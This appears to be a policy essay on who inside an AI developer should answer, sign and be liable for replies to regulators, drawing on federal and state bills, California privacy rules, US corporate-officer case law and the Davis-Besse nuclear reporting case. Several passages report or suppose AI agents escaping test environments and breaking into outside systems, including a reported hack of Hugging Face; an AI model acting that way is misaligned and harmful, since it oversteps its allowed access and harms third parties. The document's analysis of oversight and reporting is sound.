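The bill would give officials several ways to obtain documents, but no general power to subpoena a developer or make it answer written questions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could see the annual audit report on request, with permitted redactions. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could also obtain the full, unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. Regulations could require companies to include more in incident reports and in their responses to assessments. The primary contact would receive inquiries, but the bill does not expressly require anyone to reply.

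The strongest power is to order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. Suppose an official wanted to know how many times a very large developer's model had helped testers break into computers. She could email the primary contact, who might answer 14. If she doubted that number, she could order an assessment. The verification organization could demand the logs and interview the head of evaluations, because the developer must give it timely access to records, systems and personnel. The organization's lead partner would sign the result. A safety specialist would thus give the facts directly to the verification organization, and her managers would not control the final wording.

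This arrangement works only if the assessor thinks to ask about contractors. It is also slower than putting one question to one person, and it covers only the very largest companies. An official dealing with a smaller developer might have to wait for the next annual audit. If the Attorney General sued, federal court rules would allow written questions to the company. An officer or agent would have to answer them under oath, using the information available to the company, and sign the answers.

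#### Penalties for false statements

A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or give a false impression in the report it publishes with a new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a separate violation. The same maximum applies when a very large developer makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its response to an assessment. In that case, the bill does not require proof that the company knew, so a careless omission could be a violation.

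The bill has no matching ban on false statements in incident reports, but the general federal crime of knowingly lying to an agency would still apply to whoever wrote the false statement.

All these penalties fall on the company. The bill's only criminal penalty is for violating emergency orders, with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including an executive, who wilfully violates such an order or directs someone else to could face up to ten years in prison. An executive who misdescribed the model to the government before the order would face no criminal penalty under the bill.

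#### Status and state law

The bill had not passed by the end of November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said publicly that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) under federal control.

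As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a state probably could not enforce a law requiring a chief technology officer to sign incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. If Congress adopts that approach, a state could probably add a signature requirement to the federal duties.

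Ten days later, the sponsors had still not released the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, given the election results in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

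### California's privacy certifications

California does require a sworn statement from an executive under its privacy rules. The state privacy agency's regulations, in force since January 2026, apply to businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to people's privacy. These can include AI developers, such as a company that uses personal information to train a facial recognition system. Each business must assess those risks and file information about its assessments with the agency each year.

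Section 7157 of the regulations requires the person who files to be a member of the business's "executive management team" who is directly responsible for its compliance with the risk assessment rules. That person must also have "sufficient knowledge" of the assessment to provide accurate information, and the authority to submit it. Section 7124 sets equivalent conditions for the executive who certifies that the business has completed a cybersecurity audit. Both executives declare under penalty of perjury that the information they submit is true and correct.

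These conditions describe an accountable officer almost exactly. A chief executive who delegated the work and read only a summary would probably not qualify, nor would a specialist who wrote the whole assessment but is not in senior management. The agency first proposed that a board member certify the cybersecurity audit, then chose an executive closer to the work. But it did not define "sufficient knowledge", and an executive could probably acquire enough by reading the report carefully and questioning its authors.

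The oath is narrower than it first appears. The annual filing on risk assessments mainly gives their number, the period they cover, and the kinds of activity and personal information involved. The executive does not swear that an assessment reached the right conclusion. For cybersecurity, she swears that the audit took place and that the business did not try to influence the auditor. An executive can check whether her company finished an audit much more easily than whether a protocol gives reasonable assurance against a catastrophe, which may be why California could adopt this oath a year after Wiener dropped the one in SB 1047.

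The regulations require more detail about the people behind an assessment. If the agency or the attorney general requests a full risk assessment report, the business has 30 days to supply it. The report must identify the people who provided information for it, other than lawyers giving legal advice, and name those who reviewed or approved it. The approvers must include someone with a say in whether the activity goes ahead. A regulator who doubts a passage can therefore find both the people who supplied the information and a decision-maker who approved the report.

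Businesses do not have to file their first risk assessment information until 1 April 2028, so nobody can yet tell whether executives will make serious inquiries before they sign. A business that breaks the rules faces administrative fines, which were first set at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one, and rise with inflation, while the executive who signs risks prosecution for perjury.

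Each of the texts below requires the company to file or reply, but they differ in what they require of the people inside it.

| Text | Contact point | Compiler | Signatory | Liable for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version (never law) | None named | Company chooses | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer, under penalty of perjury | Signatory for perjury; company for other violations |
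| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | None named | Company chooses, but the statement must describe the signatory's checks | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer; lead auditor signs the audit | Company, with a set penalty only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 (California) | None named | Company chooses | None | Large developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | First of three named contacts | Company chooses | None required by the statute | Large developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected registration details |
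| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, as introduced) | First of three named contacts | Company for its own reports; outsiders for audits and assessments | Lead auditor or lead assessment partner | Company, up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for false registration details |
| California privacy regulations | Named in the filing | Company chooses, but the full risk report must identify contributors | Executive with responsibility, knowledge and authority, under penalty of perjury | Executive for perjury; company for administrative fines |

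## The case for the chief executive, the accountable officer and the safety specialist

Most AI laws let the company decide who answers a regulator, so the choice depends on what each candidate can do that the others cannot. Each also has its own weakness, and a law can fix some of these more easily than others.

### The chief executive

A chief executive can make a reluctant company answer. If the head of evaluations needs four engineers for a week to search old test logs and the head of product refuses to release them, the chief executive can settle the dispute in an afternoon. She can also make commitments on the company's behalf. If she tells a regulator that a model will stay off the market until it has better safeguards, the regulator has good reason to believe her, because only the board can overrule her.

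Signing would also make it harder for the chief executive to claim later that she did not know about an incident. The L.A. Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face without the company's officials knowing. Their ignorance may well have been genuine, but an executive can also benefit from never asking what her company's agents did, because she cannot lie about what she does not know. A chief executive who has to sign a list of incidents has a reason to ask, and the signed list is evidence of what she knew on that date.

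Personal liability would give the chief executive a stronger reason, because she cannot pass a criminal conviction on to shareholders. In the United States, officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026, *Corporate Governance 2026*). The company pays instead, and the fine may be too small to matter. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

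However, the chief executive has little first-hand knowledge of the tests. Lawyers would probably draft the answer, lower managers would sign sub-certifications, and she would sign a document whose sentences were all defensible but mostly uninformative. By the tenth such document, she might hardly read what she was signing. American regulators had the same worry in 2002, when they ordered chief executives to swear to their companies' accounts.

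Defenders of the chief executive can reply that she need not know the facts herself, as long as she makes sure that someone who does has checked them properly. The law can require her to describe how she did this, as the final text of SB 1047 would have. This answers the worry about empty signatures fairly well, but it does less to ensure accuracy, because a chief executive can describe her checks honestly and still not realize that a set of logs is missing.

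### Liability for having the power to prevent harm

American food and drug law contains the best-developed argument for punishing the head of a company for an offence she neither committed nor knew about. The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts hold people who control a business's policies or activities personally liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' offences. Petrin (2012), in *Circumscribing the “Prosecutor’s Ticket to Tag the Elite”*, a critique of the doctrine, stresses that this applies even to people unaware of any wrongdoing.

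The leading case concerned Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. A jury convicted its president, Dotterweich, of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although it could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that someone has to bear the risk of a dangerous product. It said Congress had chosen to put that risk on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public.

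Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Murphy wrote that guilt is personal, and that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known about the shipments. In his view, Congress could punish an officer in that position only if it said so clearly, and it had not.

The Court explained the doctrine's limits in 1975, in a case that began with letters from a regulator. Acme Markets was a grocery chain with 874 shops, 16 warehouses and about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to its president, John Park, in April 1970 about signs of rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, and again in January 1972 about rodents in Baltimore. Park consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was investigating, would correct the problem and would reply to the letter. The Baltimore vice-president replied on behalf of both Acme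 and Park. In March inspectors found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated.

Acme pleaded guilty. Park stood trial, and the jury convicted him on all five counts. The judge fined him $50 for each. In the terms used for AI developers, Park was the addressee and the person liable, while a manager much closer to the warehouse supplied the answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a prosecutor must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so, so a job title alone is not enough. If the officer produces evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

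Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable people. But the 1970 letter had warned him that his system was failing, and mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but this did not mean Park was unable to keep 16 warehouses clean.

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU do not adopt this doctrine, but the 1970 letter is a good reason to address an information demand to the chief executive, whoever answers it. Once a regulator has asked her about agents escaping from tests, she can no longer say that she had no reason to doubt her staff. She may still be able to say so if the demand goes only to a contact point in the policy department.

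Critics object mainly to convicting people who are not at fault. Justice Stewart, dissenting in Park's case, agreed that an officer could be guilty through negligence, but thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if they considered him guilty. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays, in *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, criticise the rule for making inaction a crime. In 1948 the Senate voted to change the rule to require wilful misconduct or gross negligence, but the amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House.

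The objection is much stronger when the penalty is prison rather than a $50 fine. Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) notes that the Justice Department rarely uses the doctrine to seek prison sentences for supervisors. But in the DeCoster case, a court sentenced two egg company executives to three months each after a salmonella outbreak, and in 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

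Some recent writers on AI would rather punish the company. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, draws on both Supreme Court cases but proposes a corporate offence. A company whose AI system caused enough harm would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that thousands of people can contribute to a system, which makes it hard to identify one decision-maker. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects that in the long term the law will judge the company as a whole and give little weight to managers' personal fault.

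These writers are mainly concerned with harm done by an AI system, which all of its builders may have failed to foresee. Their arguments are weaker for a company's answer to a regulator, because people decide what the answer includes. If a company reports 14 break-ins when there were 19, an investigator can usually find out who searched the logs, who checked the total and who signed the answer. The arguments would be somewhat stronger if the company had let an AI system compile the answer.

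Petrin (2026), in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, also predicts that the law will eventually judge the people in charge only by the systems and safeguards they put in place. That would be a sensible standard for a chief executive answering an information demand. She would be liable if the company had no reliable way of finding out about escaped agents, but not if one engineer hid a case from a sound search.

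### The accountable officer

Acme's Baltimore vice-president is a rough model for the accountable officer. He was much closer to the warehouse than Park was, and he could order people to clean it. In an AI company, a chief risk officer can read the full test report and question the people who wrote it. If a regulator asks a follow-up question six months later, the officer will probably remember why the company gave its first answer.

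Naming one officer also helps inside the company. An engineer who finds an unreported incident knows whom to tell, and the officer cannot assume that a colleague is handling it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already gives officers a similar duty. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) reports that a 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty to oversee a company's risks from directors to officers, each within their own area. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite’s Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) cites such developments as evidence that the line between company and personal responsibility is eroding. But officers owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a regulator who receives a false answer cannot enforce it.

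A company may appoint an officer mainly to take the blame. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* observes that most compliance and risk leaders never applied to be the "named AI accountability owner", though a growing number are becoming one. Someone who gets the job this way may get the liability without the authority. If an answer proves false, the chief executive can dismiss the officer and tell the regulator that the problem is solved.

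Outsiders can't easily tell a powerful officer from a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on, among other things, whether they have an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Microsoft scored 25 per cent on this criterion for having a Chief Responsible AI Officer. The only evidence quoted was a sentence in Microsoft's framework, under which this officer reviews changes to the company's practices before the company adopts them. An officer could have that power and still be unable to delay a release or hire another tester.

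The law could build on the "powerless" defence by making the officer liable only for what she had the power to prevent or correct, and making the chief executive liable for withholding that power. The chief executive would then have a selfish reason to give the officer real authority. The company could set out that authority in writing, including the right to obtain any record, to pay for outside help and to speak to the board without the chief executive present.

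The officer also needs to be able to refuse to sign. If the company had to tell the regulator about every refusal, and about every dismissal or replacement of the officer, the regulator would know when to look more closely. She would still not be fully independent, since the chief executive may decide her bonus and her next job. But a written list of her powers would make it much easier to prove how little power she had, which would make her less useful to the company as a scapegoat.

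### The safety specialist

A safety specialist can often answer a factual question without asking anyone. That saves time, which matters when a regulator wants to know whether an agent is still connected to somebody else's computer. It also leaves fewer chances for managers to soften bad news as they pass it up, which can happen without anyone lying. An evaluator might write that agents escaped in 3 of 40 runs and that another six runs had no logs. Her manager might summarize this as "a small number of anomalies", and the chief executive might hear that the tests found no major problems.

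Engineers and managers can differ widely in their estimates of risk for years. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

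Some regulators already go directly to specialists. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, says that bank supervisors can interview employees at all levels, and recommends a similar approach to AI. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes supervisors' regular meetings with everyone from board members to business specialists, where they might ask how someone became comfortable with a decision. Supervisors still have to rely on the company to select and organize most of what they read, because there is too much for them to go through themselves. Talking to the person who ran a test lets them check whether the selection was fair.

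*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision gives officials so much discretion that it should be used only where no other approach can work, and that frontier AI is one such field. Bank supervisors question specialists as well as senior management, but a specialist who explains a test in a meeting does not vouch for the whole bank. Banking is therefore a better argument for hearing from specialists than for making them signatories.

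If a specialist signed for the whole company, her employer could pressure her without asking her to lie. A manager who decides her pay might ask, "Are you sure that one counts?" Few companies train frontier models, so she may also worry about what her next employer will hear about her.

The safety specialist could also become liable for failures she had no power to prevent, such as another department's decision not to keep logs. She could face charges even if someone else signs the answer. Prosecutors charged engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant over answers that an executive had signed. The reasoning in Park's case does not support making a specialist answer for the whole company, because it depends on authority that she usually lacks.

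A law could protect her by limiting her liability to statements she knew were false about things she did, saw or searched for herself. It could also entitle her to see the final answer and attach a correction, which the company would have to forward unchanged. If the company dismissed or demoted her within, say, two years, the law could require it to prove that it had another reason. She should also have her own lawyer at the company's expense, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

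Whistleblower laws provide only part of this protection. SB 53 protects certain employees who report certain dangers, but a specialist who puts an unwelcome number in an official answer might not be reporting a danger. A law that requires her to answer should therefore protect her from retaliation for that answer. Even then, the law could not stop a manager from leaving her out of important meetings. These protections would make it safer for a specialist to state what she knows, but they would not give her the authority to answer for the rest of the company.

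### One demand answered in three ways

Regulators often ask for several kinds of thing at once. Slabe mentions that 15 American states demanded both records and tighter controls from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Suppose a regulator gives an AI developer 15 working days to answer this invented demand:

1. List every time this year that an agent under test reached a system outside its test environment.
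2. State whether your safeguards were adequate.
3. State what you will change, and by when.

The list of incidents is a question of *fact*, which good enough records can settle. Saying whether the safeguards were adequate requires an *assessment* against some standard, and competent people may disagree about it. The planned changes are a *commitment*, which is not true or false in the way a list of incidents is, although a company that never meant to keep it has lied about its intentions.

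The company ran 40,000 tests this year, and a search of its network logs finds 23 cases in which an agent reached an outside system. The head of evaluations knows of eight other cases in which an outside system rejected the agent's request, and the demand does not make clear whether that counts as reaching it. The head of evaluations also knows that 3,000 of the tests left no network logs, because the contractor who built their environment never switched logging on.

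Unlogged tests matter because companies do overlook intrusions. According to Slabe, Anthropic did not notice three of its own until it reviewed its tests after the attack on Hugging Face. It had been wrong about whether the test environments were sealed.

#### If the chief executive answers

The legal department drafts the reply, which states that "following a reasonable review, the company identified 23 instances". The reply mentions neither the eight rejected requests nor the 3,000 unlogged tests, because none of the drafters knew to ask about them. It describes the safeguards as "appropriate to the risks understood at the time", which is hard to disprove and gives the regulator almost no information.

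The promise is much better. The chief executive promises that from 1 March no agent will run in an environment without network logging. She moves eight engineers to the logging work and delays a model by three weeks so that they can finish it.

#### If the chief risk officer answers

The chief risk officer asks the head of evaluations what the search could not cover, so in her answer to the regulator she discloses the 3,000 unlogged tests as well as the 23 cases. She leaves out the rejected requests because she considers them failed attempts. She compares the safeguards with the company's published safety framework and concludes that they were adequate for ordinary tests but not for tests of hacking ability.

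She also promises complete logging by 1 March, "subject to available resources". In January the head of research reassigns the engineers to a new training run. The chief risk officer objects but cannot get them back, and the company misses the deadline.

#### If the head of evaluations answers

The head of evaluations finishes the list in four days. She identifies each of the 23 cases, lists the eight rejected requests separately so that the regulator can decide whether to count them, and explains why 3,000 tests are missing. On the fifth day her manager reads the draft and asks whether the unlogged tests are really "in scope". She keeps them in if she has strong legal protection, but might not otherwise.

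The safety specialist's assessment is more detailed than the chief risk officer's, but she designed some of the safeguards, so she is partly assessing her own work. She can promise that her team will check for logging before each test. For any other change, including changes to the contractor's environments, she can only tell the regulator what she has recommended.

#### Dividing the answer

In this example, the head of evaluations should sign the list. Her signature should cover what she searched, how, and what she could not search, because she cannot honestly vouch that no other cases exist.

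The chief risk officer is better placed to sign the assessment because she understands the tests but is far enough from them to criticize them. If the head of evaluations disagrees with her, she should attach that view. Her reasons will be more useful to the regulator than her verdict. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, the regulator can reach its own verdict once the company has explained which standard it used, what evidence it considered and what it was unsure about.

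An oath would add little to an assessment if the law never defined "adequate". American senators may be about to create this problem. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. If the law left that undefined, an officer who swore that her company was taking such steps would mostly be swearing to her own opinion, as would one who certified "reasonable assurance" under the June 2024 version of SB 1047.

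The chief executive should sign the commitment, since she controls the engineers and the release date. She should specify what will change, who will do the work and when they will finish, so that the regulator can later check whether she kept the commitment.

A response signed by three people could still omit something. If the head of evaluations vouches only for her search, the chief risk officer only for her judgement and the chief executive only for her promises, a second contractor's tests might go unmentioned because nobody asked about them. The chief executive can remove most of this risk by also declaring that she ordered every department and contractor to cooperate, gave the other two signatories everything they asked for, and did not change their sections or tell anyone else to. She knows all of this first-hand because these are her own actions.

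## Davis-Besse: an executive signed and engineers were prosecuted

In the autumn of 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio answered a formal demand from the NRC about cracks in its reactor, and important parts of the answer were false. A vice president certified it. Prosecutors later charged a manager, an engineer and a contractor who had worked on it, but not the vice president. Drafts, emails and internal sign-off sheets that came out in two trials and a regulator's hearing show how the answer passed from the engineers who wrote it to the executive who signed it.

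### The duty to answer under oath

Under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations, a reactor operator must, as a condition of its licence, answer when the NRC requests information to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke that licence. The answer must be in writing, and someone must sign it under oath or affirmation. Section 50.9 requires whatever an operator tells the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The NRC applies this rule to telephone calls and presentation slides as well as sworn letters, and the rule makes no exception for honest mistakes.

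The oath is mainly a reminder of the duty to tell the truth. The NRC issued its guidance on oaths on 22 August 2001, while the Davis-Besse engineers were still drafting their answer. Under the guidance, replies to notices sent to many plants needed an oath only if the NRC explicitly asked for one, as it had in this case. Companies also had to keep a list of authorized signatories so that inspectors could confirm that a signatory had the authority to sign, but the guidance did not require the signatory to know anything about the subject.

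### The bulletin of August 2001

The reactor at Davis-Besse heats water at roughly 140 times normal air pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's domed lid has 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, running through it so that operators can lower control rods into the reactor. The lid is made of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining, and boric acid can eat away the carbon steel if it leaks out.

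In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a crack that ran almost halfway around a nozzle. A nozzle in that condition could blow out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, 2011) explains that the discovery alarmed the NRC because the agency had assumed a leak would leave large, obvious deposits of boric acid long before a nozzle became dangerous. At Oconee the only sign on top of the lid was a deposit smaller than a cubic inch, which looked like a piece of popcorn.

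On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. They had 30 days to describe their inspections of the previous four years, what they had found, and anything that had stopped inspectors from seeing the bare metal. The NRC considered Davis-Besse highly susceptible to cracking. It told the operators of such plants that they needed to inspect every nozzle visually, with no insulation or old deposits in the way. Any operator that did not plan to inspect before the end of the year had to justify waiting.

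The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown in April 2002, because stopping early would be expensive. Its past inspections provided little evidence to support waiting. Inspectors could see the lid only by pushing a camera on a pole through 18 small openings around the edge, and in 2000 boric acid had completely blocked several of them. In 1996, Prasoon Goyal, a design engineer, had suggested cutting access doors, but managers put the work off for financial reasons and never had it done.

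### How the company made its first answer

Rodney Cook, an outside contractor, coordinated the reply. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had inspected and cleaned the lid in 2000, drafted the passage on past inspections, and Goyal reviewed it. A federal appeals court later described the drafting in an opinion attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice of Material* (2010). Siemaszko first wrote that the 2000 inspection had covered 95 per cent of the nozzles. Goyal questioned the figure because he knew how much boric acid had been on the lid. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and when Cook asked what that meant, Siemaszko told him 90 per cent.

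That figure was still in the text on 23 August, when Cook emailed the team the engineers' comments with his replies (Cook (2001), in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*). The email shows an ordinary and fairly conscientious edit. One engineer objected that the draft described the 1998 inspection using the technical name of a formal leak test, which the engineer had not performed. The clean draft that Cook sent the same morning no longer used that name (Cook (2001), in *Serial 2731*). For reasons he had given in an earlier email, Cook declined to add a promise that the company would use another kind of test on any nozzle that inspectors could not fully see. The engineers' comments got the test's name corrected but not the figure, which was wildly wrong.

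The letter FENOC sent on 4 September apparently no longer gave the number of nozzles it had inspected, since the government's lawyers say FENOC first told the NRC that number in a telephone call in October. The letter was still misleading. It said that the insulation above the lid did not interfere with inspection, that inspectors in 2000 had found "some accumulation" of boric acid, and that there was no visible evidence of leaking nozzles. It did not mention that the acid had flowed out of the openings like lava, or that workers had used hot water and metal bars to break it up.

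Before the letter could go out, managers had to sign an internal concurrence sheet called the Green Sheet, a form of sub-certification. The sheet listed David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, as the manager responsible for the answer's completeness and accuracy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *David Geisen; Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities (Effective Immediately)* (2006). He managed about 42 people and had not helped draft the letter.

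Geisen's account of his review comes from a brief by his lawyers, *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen* (Geisen, 2009), so it is partisan, but it does not flatter him much. On 28 August he read the draft to see whether it made sense to him, checked that the engineers had signed, and signed it himself. At his criminal trial he said he had gone through the sections on plant design to make sure that they "sounded right". On 30 August he signed again on behalf of his director, Steven Moffitt, after checking that the managers who reported to Moffitt had approved the letter. Geisen was one of those managers, so he was partly relying on his own signature from two days earlier.

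Guy Campbell, FENOC's vice president for nuclear operations, signed last. The draft of 23 August already included his certification, ready for a notary. In it he stated that he was authorized to file the answer on behalf of the two electricity companies that owned the plant, and that its contents were true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The NRC's guidance from the day before the draft offered a declaration without that qualifier, but only as an alternative to notarization.

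Campbell may well have believed every word. But the qualifier meant that he vouched for little more than that belief, which depended on a sheet of signatures from people who had mostly checked for other signatures.

### Two months of corrections

The NRC found the first answer incomplete and confusing, particularly about the extent of past inspections. On 28 September it warned FENOC that it would order the plant to shut down in December unless the company gave a better justification.

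Managers now took over much of the explaining to the NRC. On 3 October Geisen told NRC staff by telephone that the 2000 inspection had covered "100 percent" of the lid, apart from four or five nozzles hidden by boric acid. He then had Siemaszko compile a table of each nozzle's results. On 11 October Geisen presented a slide at the NRC's headquarters stating that every nozzle had been verified as free of popcorn-like deposits, based on video recordings from 1998 or 2000.

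Six days later FENOC sent a second written answer, giving the number of nozzles inspectors had viewed in each of three years. At Geisen's trial, prosecutors showed the jury the inspection videos and a report on what was visible in them.

| Year of inspection | Nozzles viewed, according to FENOC's letter of 17 October | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles the video showed to be free of deposits |
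|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

A careful reader could have found a problem without the videos. In the same letter, FENOC wrote that 19 of the nozzles hidden in 2000 had also been hidden in 1998. By FENOC's count, inspectors had not seen those 19 in either year, although Geisen's slide had stated that the recordings from those two years covered all of them. The company's figure for 2000 had also fallen from about 64 nozzles to 45 within two weeks.

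On 30 October FENOC sent photographs of the lid, which Geisen had labelled. The NRC later concluded that many labels named the wrong nozzle, that some pictures were copies of others with the label changed, and that the selection left out the worst deposits. Geisen and his colleagues also briefed the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety in November.

On 4 December the NRC let the plant keep running until 16 February 2002, later than the NRC's own deadline but earlier than FENOC had wanted. The NRC cited the company's letters and described the commitments in the last one, dated 30 November, as integral to its decision.

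When FENOC shut the reactor down in February, ultrasonic tests found cracked nozzles. On 6 March workers discovered that acid had eaten a cavity up to 18 centimetres long all the way through the carbon steel, which was nearly 17 centimetres thick. Only the stainless steel lining, 5 to 8 millimetres thick, was holding back the cooling water. There was no accident, but the NRC later wrote that it would probably have acted immediately to shut the plant down if it had known the truth in the autumn.

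### What the company paid

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history, and FENOC paid it. The penalty covered the damage to the reactor as well as the inaccurate information.

The criminal case cost more. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) describes an agreement in which prosecutors deferred charges against the company in return for more than $23 million in fines and $4.3 million for community projects. FENOC admitted the government could prove that its employees, acting on its behalf, had knowingly misled the NRC. The department said the amount reflected the revenue the company gained by delaying the inspection. A fine set this way removes the profit from a false answer, but a company that expects to escape detection might still give one.

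Goyal and three other employees signed similar agreements. A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook. Prosecutors had also offered Geisen an agreement before the indictment, but he turned it down.

Prosecutors used the general federal law against lying to a government agency, which does not require an oath. They combined it with a provision that treats someone who helps commit a federal crime, or causes another person to commit it, like the person who carries it out. Geisen could therefore face prison for approving the letters and for what he told the NRC in meetings, even though he had not sworn to any of the letters.

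### What Geisen knew

The jury heard much evidence that Geisen knew about the state of the lid. He had supervised the 2000 shutdown and seen photographs of boric acid pouring from the openings. In June 2001 he had approved a memorandum in which Goyal noted that a large leak had prevented detailed inspection of the nozzles. He told investigators that he had looked at images from the inspection videos at Siemaszko's desk. After the cavity was found, he told a consultant that those videos had made him realize the lid was not completely clean.

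His defence was that receiving information is different from having it in mind. Goyal's warnings reached him as copies of emails, among 15 to 40 messages a day, and none carried the label his staff used for matters needing action. He had authorized the hot-water cleaning in 2000 and believed it had worked. His lawyers accused the NRC of *imputation*, or treating everything in a manager's files as something he knew. They argued that this is a fair way to judge a company, but that an individual accused of lying must actually have known his statement was false when he made it.

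The distinction is sound, and it helps Geisen more with the first letter than with his claims in October. Someone else wrote the letter of 4 September, and he read it once, at a busy time. He made the October claims himself, after the NRC had asked specifically about the extent of the inspections, and he was free to watch the tapes again before he spoke.

#### The jury

At the end of October 2007 the jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook of all charges. The convictions covered the letter of 4 September and the wider concealment in later letters and meetings, as well as two letters dated 30 October. The jury acquitted Geisen on the count for the letter of 17 October, even though that letter contained the false nozzle numbers.

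The judge sentenced him to four months of home confinement with electronic monitoring, three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine. He also could not work for any NRC licence holder while on probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

The judge had told the jurors that they could treat *deliberate ignorance* as knowledge. A person is deliberately ignorant if he realizes that a statement is very probably false and avoids finding out. Geisen's lawyers considered this instruction dangerous because jurors may confuse deliberate ignorance with negligence, which was not the crime. In a Supreme Court brief on the website of NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, they conceded that the evidence of his negligence as a manager was "substantial".

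The appeals court rejected that argument in July 2010, although one of its three judges dissented in part. It held that the instruction was proper and that enough evidence supported each conviction. The government's lawyers also argued that any error would have been harmless, since the evidence also supported actual knowledge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

#### The licensing board

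Geisen's other case began on 4 January 2006, two weeks before prosecutors announced the indictment. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) banned him from nuclear work for five years, effective immediately, for deliberate misconduct. He demanded a quick hearing, but the staff wanted to wait for the criminal trial. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006), the five commissioners who head the agency refused to delay the case, but they paused it in January 2007. He had his hearing in December 2008, almost three years into the ban.

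An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board held the hearing. Its three judges sat within the NRC but were separate from the staff who had issued the order. In August 2009 two of the three voted to lift the ban, finding that the staff had not shown that Geisen more likely than not knew his statements were false when he made them. That standard is lower than a criminal court's, so on the face of it the board should have found it easier than the jury to decide against him.

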